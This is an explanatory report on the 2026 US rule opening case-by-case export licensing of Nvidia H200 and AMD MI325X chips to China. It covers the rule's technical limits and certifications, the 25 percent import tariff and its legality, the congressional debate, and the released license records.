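# The 2026 US rule opening case-by-case licensing of Nvidia H200-class chips to China

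## What the rule requires and how the government is paid

On January 15, 2026, the US government eased its policy on licenses for American companies to sell certain artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules and decides on licenses, had applied a presumption of denial, meaning that applicants should expect refusal. It now reviews applications case by case, judging each on its facts with no guarantee of approval. The new policy covers the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and less powerful chips (together, H200-class chips), which companies install in data centers to train and run AI models. A 25 percent import tariff that took effect the same day gives the government a share of the sales.

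### Background

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023. Nvidia and AMD then made weaker chips that stayed under the limits, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies recounts in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* Nvidia's was the H20. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025, according to the Tax Policy Center, and lifted the ban three months later, as Becher describes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, both companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from the permitted sales. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Fortune (2025) that he saw the payment as an add-on to a concession Washington had already made in trade talks. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licenses did not explicitly state the payment as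 a condition.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved customers in China buy the H200 and similar chips, this time in exchange for a 25 percent share. The H200 was a larger concession than the H20 because it has nearly seven times the computing power and Nvidia had designed it for the world market without regard to the export limits. BIS issued the rule five weeks later, without a public comment period. In the BIS announcement, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

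### The two performance limits

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

TPP, the export rules' measure of computing power, is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The multiplication puts different number formats on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time. Nvidia rates the H200 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The 16-bit rate is half as high and gives the same product. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as fast for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros. That rate would put the H200 over the limit, but the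 export rules count only the dense rate.

Total DRAM bandwidth is the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory. It often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a large model for users, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data.

The figures below follow from the specifications that Nvidia and AMD publish. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's.

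| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions, dense) | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, above both |

The MI325X clears the TPP limit by less than half a percent, so BIS probably drew the line with that chip in mind.

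In the rule's summary, BIS adds the condition that the chips must have been "commercially available in the United States" when it published the rule. The amended regulation contains no such condition. The law firm Covington (2026) lists commercial availability under the first certification, but that paragraph covers only how many units the applicant has shipped to commercial customers in the United States. A chip that fell below both limits but went on sale in the United States after January 15, 2026 would qualify under the regulation, which is the binding text, but not under the summary. BIS could refuse the license in either case.

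### The certifications

The applicant must also provide nine certifications or commit to submitting them before export. Otherwise, BIS reviews the application under the old presumption of denial.

The applicant must first report the chip's specifications and the number of units it has shipped for use in the United States, and explain any change to those specifications since launch. It must then certify, with supporting data, that exports to China will not delay any existing or new US order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that production for China will not take capacity at foundries (factories that make chips under contract) that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for American users. This promise appears demanding because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so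 unless it has capacity to spare, an H200 for China can displace a better chip for an American buyer.

The third certification concerns the 50 percent cap on how much of a chip model may go to China and Macau. In the fourth, the applicant certifies that the chips will not be used for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No party to the sale may be under certain US sanctions or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a special license. The applicant must also confirm that none of these listed or military users will get remote access to the chips, for example by renting them from a cloud provider.

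The applicant must obtain a description of how the ultimate consignee, the party in China that finally receives the chips, screens its customers, and pass it to BIS. The applicant must also list the intended remote users that are located in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company there. For a Chinese cloud provider, that list could include nearly all of its customers.

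If the consignee rents out computing power, a further certification covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training that are needed to run it. The consignee may not transfer weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the license application, or without permission from BIS. It also may not give barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Read literally, the clause on weights would stop such a company from publishing a model trained on the chips for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do with their models. The rule does not address that case.

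The applicant must then describe the consignee's physical security. The regulation sets no minimum standard for it.

The last requirement is that an independent laboratory review every shipment before export, though it may test a representative sample that it selects itself. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there, have no financial stake in any party to the sale and be free of control from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. It confirms that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips do not exceed what the applicant stated. BIS may disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it names another. In its January announcement, BIS said that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the regulation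 contains no security test, and the tests it does require cannot show who will use the chips.

An applicant that satisfies all nine points qualifies only for a review. BIS calls the policy discretionary, and BIS and the other reviewing agencies may still refuse a license. BIS also reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

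### How the 50 percent cap works

In the rule's explanatory preamble, BIS says the number of units of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the number customers have received for use in the United States. The regulation itself sets this cap in aggregate TPP, and counts shipments of the same chip for US use from its commercial launch to the date of the license application.

Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s for use in the United States. Their aggregate TPP is 1,000,000 × 15,832, or 15.832 billion. The cap is half of that, 7.916 billion, which equals 500,000 H200s. Counting units gives the same answer because each H200 has the same TPP. The two methods give different answers only if the exported version is slower and BIS still treats it as the same product. If the exported chip had a TPP of 12,000, about 660,000 would fit under the cap. But the regulation defines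 the product by its specifications, so a slower H200 would more likely count as a new product with its own allowance.

That allowance might be zero for a chip made only for China, because the cap is half of a chip's American sales and such a chip has none. The cap therefore discourages companies from designing new chips for the Chinese market, as Nvidia did with the H20. It would also make it hard for the H20 to qualify for case-by-case review, even though the chip is far below both performance limits.

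The cap is looser than it may sound for a chip with large American sales. The allowance grows with every new US sale, because the American total accumulates from launch and never falls, even when customers retire old chips. If the American total in the example rose to 1,200,000 before a later application, the allowance would rise to 600,000.

The wording leaves some doubt about whether the cap applies to each license separately or to all shipments to China and Macau combined. Covington reads it as applying to chips exported "under the license", but in the preamble BIS refers to aggregate shipments, which suggests a running total. If American shipments were 1,000,000, the cap would be 500,000, and two licenses for 400,000 H200s each would fall below it separately but exceed it together. The running total fits the text better, since a limit that restarted with each license would restrain very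 little.

### From Taiwan to China by way of the United States

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips shipped from there to China without passing through the United States do not qualify for case-by-case review. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another of items subject to US export rules), for exports from abroad and for transfers within China. It also kept the presumption for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a Chinese firm has a better chance of getting a license for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. BIS had required licenses for such companies since November 2023, and it restated the requirement in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

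A qualifying chip therefore travels from Taiwan to the United States, where the importer declares it to customs and pays the duty. The laboratory tests a sample and issues a certificate, the exporter submits the certificate to BIS, and the shipment leaves for China under its license. This route lets the government inspect the chips and tax them as imports. *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, from the Congressional Research Service, recounts that the White House described the route in December, with a "security review" in the United States and collection of the 25 percent when the chips arrive from Taiwan.

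The tariff rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. Trump imposed it on January 14 in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The duty covers far fewer chips than the export rule does. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products*, a chip owes it only in one of two narrow bands:

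- TPP between 14,000 and 17,500, with memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s, which captures the H200
- TPP between 20,800 and 21,100, with memory bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 GB/s, which captures the MI325X

The H20 and the B200 fall outside both bands and owe nothing under this tariff.

Even inside the bands, most chips that stay in the country are exempt. The exemptions cover data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer and industrial products, and the public sector. The law firm White & Case concludes in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* that the duty is in practice a charge on chips that come in for testing and go on to China. But customs counts a site as a US data center only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, so a smaller center that bought H200s would have to claim another exemption.

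Customs charges the 25 percent duty on the value the importer declares when the chips arrive, although Trump had spoken of a share of sales. If an importer declared 10,000 H200s at an illustrative $30,000 each, the duty on the $300 million shipment would be $75 million. If the declared value were $20,000 per chip and the Chinese customer paid $30,000, the duty would be $50 million, or about 17 percent of the sale. When the chips arrive inside servers, the duty applies to the value of the whole server.

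### Why the charge is an import tariff

Two laws restrict how the government can collect money from these exports. The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs BIS licenses, bars any fee for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. In 2025, former officials cited the fee ban against the H20 deal, according to Export Compliance Daily, and the Tax Policy Center considered the deal's 15 percent payment effectively an export tax. A duty charged when the chips arrive in the United States is formally neither an export tax nor a license fee. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) called it an apparent "constitutional workaround", and the think tank CNAS (2026) thought the testing requirement might plausibly serve the same purpose, as well as verifying the chips.

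It is disputed whether structuring the charge as a tariff makes it legal. The legal publication Lawfare published an argument that the charge is illegal because a percentage of revenue is a "fee" under the 2018 act and payment for market access is a tax that only Congress can impose. The charge may also violate the ban on export taxes, according to the same argument. *AI Chips for China*, from heise online, notes that the Supreme Court has read that ban to cover taxes that "directly burden the export process". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Court struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo even though the government had defended it as a user fee. A challenger could point out that this tariff exempts nearly every chip that stays in the country and applies to those that leave.

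Defenders have a good answer on the power to tax, because Congress delegated authority over imports in Section 232, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that the section allows charges on imports as well as quotas. The objection based on the fee ban also looks weaker here than it did against the H20 deal, because Customs, not BIS, collects the money, and the importer of a China-bound H200 owes the duty even if BIS later refuses the license.

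The export clause is a harder problem for the government. On the H20 deal, the Cato Institute thought the constitutional objection was weaker for chips shipped to China from another country, because those are not exported "from any State", but it held that the fee ban still applied. Routing the H200 through the United States let the administration use Section 232 but lost it that defense. A court would have to decide whether an import duty on chips that enter the country only to be re-exported is really an export duty. Someone would also have to sue, and the chipmakers, who pay the duty, have the most to lose if the arrangement collapses.

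### Refunds and later changes

Customs law ordinarily lets importers reclaim most of a duty when they export the goods, a refund known as drawback. Trump's proclamation rules this out for the chips, as the law firm Gibson Dunn confirms. With drawback, the tariff would have raised almost nothing from sales to China. Importers also cannot easily avoid the duty by using a foreign trade zone, where companies can store and process goods before paying duty. The export rule requires testing inside US customs territory, and customs law treats these zones as outside it.

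As of late August 2026, the tariff remained as Trump had imposed it, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*. The Commerce Department had not published the update on the data center market that it owed the president by July 1, which could lead him to change the tariff. The exemption at stake let about $143.2 billion of computer processing units enter the country almost untouched by the duty in the first half of 2026, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was still describing a broad semiconductor tariff as a plan, Law360 reported in *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

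### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS's interim final rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, appears to leave the January policy unchanged. BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), so Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP, equivalent to about 758 H200s, to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its concern is data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting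 GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand among the changes, but no change to case-by-case review of H200-class chips for China.

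## The case for licensed sales and the case against them in Congress

The administration and Nvidia defend the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Critics in both parties reply that computing power is what China's AI companies lack most, and that the United States should not sell it to them. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would ban sales of newer chips and add conditions to H200 licenses but still allow them.

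### Dependence on American chips

David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own (Khawam, 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). In this view, the earlier restrictions gave the Chinese chip designers Huawei and Cambricon customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and the United States lost both revenue and leverage, since it can threaten to cut off only buyers who depend on its chips. Kessler said more generally in the BIS announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology".

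Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar argument on an earnings call in May 2025, before the H200 decision. He said that China would have AI in any case, and that the question was whether it would run on American platforms. Software ties developers to a platform. Most AI programs run on Nvidia chips through CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code. Supporters add that Chinese revenue helps pay for research in the United States. Nvidia called the H200 decision "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (quoted in Moretti, 2026, *U.S. chip policy on China*).

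The think tank ITIF (2025) argued that Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips even when they were worse, so the American ban had served China's purpose.

Critics doubt that sales would slow China's chip industry. Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), so Huawei can sell everything it makes even if China imports H200s. The Chinese government can also use its purchasing rules to reserve part of the market for domestic chips. The same analysis cites a forecast that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, would increase its output for Huawei about 2.75-fold during 2026. According to Khawam, Wei Shaojun, a vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media in January that the purpose of importing chips "is to catch up better".

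The critics have the stronger case while chips are scarce. If Chinese production came closer to meeting demand, Huawei would lose more sales to Nvidia, provided that Beijing allowed the imports, which it has restricted. But the two sides' claims also limit each other, because the more H200s replace Huawei chips, the less they add to China's computing power.

### How the H200 compares with other chips

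Supporters stress that the H200, part of the Hopper generation from 2022, is no longer Nvidia's best product. ITIF therefore rejected the claim by some Democratic senators that the sales would "squander America's primary advantage in the AI race."

Critics compare the H200 with the chips China can make itself. The Institute for Progress found that the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's best chip in late 2025. The 910C figures below are calculated from those percentages.

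| Chip | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | about 3,200 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 |

Huawei's practical disadvantage is larger than the table shows, because its software malfunctions more often, especially in large clusters. Under the roadmap Huawei published in September 2025, it would not have a chip to match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027.

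The H200 is slower than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but a company can compensate by buying more of them, so performance per dollar matters more than performance per chip. The Institute for Progress estimated that, on 8-bit training calculations, a cluster of H200s delivers about 70 percent as much performance per dollar as a cluster of B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chips. A Chinese developer could therefore match an American training cluster for roughly 50 percent more money. Running finished models often costs about the same on either chip.

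That result depends on the number format. Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which is faster but less precise. If American developers learned to train large models that way, the H200 would fall to about a fifth of the B300's performance per dollar. In December 2025, no developer was known to be doing so at scale, and 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still relied mainly on Hopper chips. So the argument that the H200 is outdated was weak when BIS issued the rule, though it grows stronger as American companies install newer chips.

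### How much computing power the sales would add

Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026 that China's shortage of advanced chips was "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. He pointed to Chinese scientists who agreed. Alibaba's top AI scientist had put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in AI within five years at no more than 20 percent, citing a lack of computing power as the main reason.

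CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates how far the sales could relieve that shortage. It assumes that Nvidia had sold two million H200s by the end of 2025, 85 percent of them for use in the United States. The 50 percent cap would then allow China 850,000, half of the 1.7 million sold for US use. Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s. The paper projects that Chinese factories would produce the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so exports at the cap would provide about 2.3 times as much computing power as a year of domestic production.

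The figure for Chinese production is the average of two widely different forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expected 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 230,000 H200-equivalents. Bloomberg reported plans for 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a more powerful model, or about 555,000 H200-equivalents. Depending on the forecast, exports at the cap would equal 1.6 to 3.9 times China's production.

Chris McGuire reaches a similar result in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire assumes American customers bought two million H200s, which puts the cap at one million, and calculates that one million chips would increase the computing power China installs in 2026 by 250 percent. That implies Chinese production of about 400,000 H200-equivalents, so the two estimates agree on China's output and differ mainly on American sales.

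Both estimates could be too low, because other chips also fall below the rule's limits. CNAS estimates that the total would reach 2.3 million H200-equivalents if BIS licensed all of them, including Nvidia's H100. The estimates could also be too high, because they assume that Chinese companies receive every permitted chip and buy no fewer Huawei chips as a result. BIS had approved nearly 880,000 H200-class chips by May 2026, close to the estimated cap, but PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) notes that approval does not mean a sale was completed.

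The United States could keep its lead in AI computing power even if China gained a large amount. The Institute for Progress expected the United States to add 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling. Unlimited H200 exports would cut that ratio to between about 1.2 and 6.7, depending on Chinese demand and the use of 4-bit calculations. The 50 percent cap should keep the ratio well above the low end of that range. CNAS opposes the sales but concedes that the lead would widen if American computing power kept tripling each year while exports to China stayed fixed.

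### Military use and the vetting of buyers

Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objects to the likely buyers. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), he called Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies" that spy on the United States. The Defense Department lists both as having ties to China's military. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compared the chip sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Anthropic and Nvidia both have a commercial interest in the issue, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips and Nvidia profits from selling to them.

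The administration responds that BIS licenses only buyers who meet the rule's conditions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed license terms. In November, after the House committee released license records, a BIS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and that BIS had reviewed them for more than half a year.

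Critics reply that nobody can verify these conditions inside China. Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a cloud provider such as Alibaba might be unable to refuse a military customer or report one to the United States. A buyer can also act as a front. CNAS points to the chip company Sophgo, through which Huawei probably obtained nearly three million chips from TSMC despite US restrictions. Those chips were made to order in Taiwan, outside the H200 licensing process, but the case shows that a supplier may not know who its real customer is. McGuire adds that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knew a certification was false.

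Civilian buyers may also help China's military without giving it any chips. Research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited by CNAS, found that nearly three-quarters of the organizations that won several AI contracts from the military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, notes that scholars have found dozens of military tenders for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

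John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick on January 28, 2026, that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek train models more efficiently and that China's military later used DeepSeek's models. Nvidia responded that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military, which would have no reason to depend on American ones. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that the military will buy H200s, but it does not address the military's use of models that civilian companies train on them.

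One partial remedy is software that reports a chip's location. CNAS suggested that BIS require it, since Nvidia had reportedly developed such a system. The software could show that someone had moved a chip to a military site, but not that a military customer was renting it remotely.

### Supply for American customers

Nvidia said in December 2025 that licensed H200 sales to China would not affect its ability to supply customers in the United States, and the rule requires applicants to certify the same. Critics doubt that any chipmaker can honestly certify this. The H200 and Blackwell chips compete for TSMC's production lines, advanced packaging, and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data.

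All of these were scarce when BIS issued the rule. TSMC's chief executive had said its most advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, according to CNAS. SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its output through 2026. Its competitor Micron could meet only half to two-thirds of demand from its main customers.

Nvidia's assurance is plausible for H200s it already had in stock, because selling those takes nothing from current production, but it is harder to believe for newly made ones. The rule also protects only American buyers, so an exporter could divert chips from customers in allied countries and still meet the condition.

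### Payment and precedent

A separate objection was that the 25 percent charge does not make a dangerous chip safer, and that there was little reason to restrict the chip if it is not dangerous. Previous administrations had told China that national security export controls were not negotiable, and Khawam writes that the reversals on the H20 and H200 turned those controls into a flexible tool of trade policy. China could conclude that it can also bargain for the next generation of chips.

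Supporters answer that Trump kept Blackwell chips out of the deal. But the reasoning behind the rule is that China may buy an older chip in proportion to that chip's American sales, and this would apply to Blackwell once Nvidia has replaced it. McGuire calculated that applying the same formula to the GB300, a Blackwell product, could permit 2.5 million sales in 2027 and increase the computing power China installs that year by more than 1,000 percent.

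### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress had tried to limit chip sales before the H200 rule. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, Republican Senator Jim Banks's proposal to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Negotiators dropped it from the annual defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. BIS then included a similar idea in the rule's certifications on American supply.

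Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. Moolenaar and five other Republicans were the original cosponsors, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, with one member voting present, Roll Call (2026) reported. Democrats including Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported it after the committee added a two-year ban on chip sales to China and other adversaries, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026).

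The committee's version would require the Commerce Department to refuse every license for chips above the H200's class, such as Blackwell. It would also bar licenses for many chips first sold after January 1, 2026, even if they were no better than the H200, to keep Nvidia from designing a new product just under the limit.

For the H200, the department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, and Congress could pass a joint resolution to block the sale. The president could veto the resolution, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s. Khawam notes that members have introduced about 300 resolutions under it and that none has stopped a sale. The notice would still tell Congress about each license before it took effect.

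The House version would also have temporarily interrupted the H200 policy. It would have canceled existing H200 licenses and frozen new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for keeping the US lead in AI.

Sacks publicly agreed with a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority. That objection is weak as constitutional law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and the president controls these exports only under authority that Congress delegated.

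Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30, 2026, with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Its other original sponsors were the Republicans Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts and the Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Catherine Cortez Masto. Warren predicted in the Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that China would use American technology, copy it and then drive American companies out of business.

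In July, senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to their draft of the annual defense bill and shortened its ban on the most advanced chips from two years to 18 months. This version would let H200 sales continue on stricter terms. According to a summary from Banks reproduced in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress, before licensing less advanced AI chips, that the exports will not reduce American supply, break existing limits on users or give unauthorized parties remote access. The January rule places similar duties on the exporter, whereas the act would make the government vouch for each point. The department could use this requirement to stop the sales if it doubted the assurances, but the requirement would not prevent a department that favored the sales from certifying them.

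The administration saw no need for a change. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by then.

### Remote access and the December hearing

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Republican Representative Mike Lawler, addresses rented computing power. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would clarify that BIS can control some foreign use of American chips over a network, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains. The bill would not stop licensed H200 shipments to China, and it might increase demand for them, because Chinese companies that could no longer rent chips abroad would have more reason to buy their own.

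On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include AI OVERWATCH and two other chip bills in the final defense bill. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The package keeps the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips, gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and includes remote-access language backed by Republican Senator Dave McCormick.

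The Chip Security Act, also in the package, would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, presumably including licensed H200s. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China, a more direct way to slow Huawei than selling Nvidia chips that compete with its own. None of the three had become law by December 5, but McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected Congress to pass them by the end of the year.

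Scott gave his approval shortly before opening a committee hearing with Huang that mostly concerned smuggling. Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors to justify sales to China more broadly, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against the GAIN AI Act and asked why Huang now claimed to support it. Huang did not recall the comment. Faisal reported that Warren summed up the AI OVERWATCH Act as "Don't send chips to China", but the bill would still allow the Commerce Department to license the H200.

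## Who received licenses and whether the checks worked

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the number exporters had applied to sell. Reporters later found empty offices at the addresses of two companies BIS had cleared to handle the chips. There is much less public evidence on the other safeguards, partly because few chips had reached China by the summer.

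### The released records

Export license applications are normally confidential. The Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure when withholding the information would be against the national interest, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on November 19, 2026 to release the H200 records on that ground, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), calls the release the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

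A BIS summary dated May 11, 2026 shows that exporters had applied to sell 3,444,160 chips and that BIS had approved 25.5 percent of them across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee gave quantities for four prominent buyers: the internet companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and the carmaker BYD.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
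|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

People familiar with the approvals told the New York Times that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, including Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary. They also said BYD had approval for tens of thousands of chips, but the records contradict this.

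The committee's totals combine Nvidia's H200 with AMD's MI325X, so they do not show how much of the approved volume belonged to each company. They also do not show how many applications BIS refused. About 2.56 million of the requested chips were still unapproved on May 11, but these could include chips from applications that BIS had returned without a decision, was still reviewing, or had approved for a smaller quantity. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals.

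Some requests were very large. On December 19, 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before the rule took effect, Nvidia applied to export 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone. BIS had approved a third of that number for Tencent by May. Exporters sought 948,950 chips for Alibaba and its subsidiaries, according to Caixin's *美国接受中企340万颗芯片出口申请 仅批87.9万大量未出货* (2026), and BIS approved about 8 percent. The requests may overstate what the buyers wanted, because exporters lose little by asking for too many.

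### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Congress required the list in Section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021. The list covers companies operating in the United States that the department considers part of China's military or contributors to China's defense industry. A company that makes no weapons can qualify through research ties or government programs.

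The list mainly restricts whom the Pentagon may buy from and does not oblige BIS to refuse an export license. The January rule excludes military users and companies on the Commerce Department's separate Entity List. BIS could therefore approve a sale to Tencent if it concluded that Tencent was a civilian company and would use the chips for civilian work. But BIS could also have treated the Pentagon's finding as a reason to refuse.

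The Pentagon had put Tencent on the list in January 2025, so BIS knew about the listing when it approved 150,000 chips. Bloomberg Law reported that the Pentagon added some other buyers only after BIS had approved their licenses.

Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters it was "astonishing" that listed companies had received more than 30 percent of the chips sent to China (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The four companies were approved to receive 272,000 chips, or 31 percent of the total approved, but as of May 11 BIS had marked the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped."

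### Maginfra and New Matrix

The more serious evidence against the vetting concerns two little-known companies. One is Maginfra, a Beijing company that BIS had cleared to handle H200s. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that Maginfra's office appeared to be unused. Analysts link the company to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

On November 7, the Times reported similar findings about New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), the Business Times' reprint of the investigation, describes the company's listed address in an industrial park in northwest Beijing as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list New Matrix, and a receptionist and a manager at the park's property agency had no record of it.

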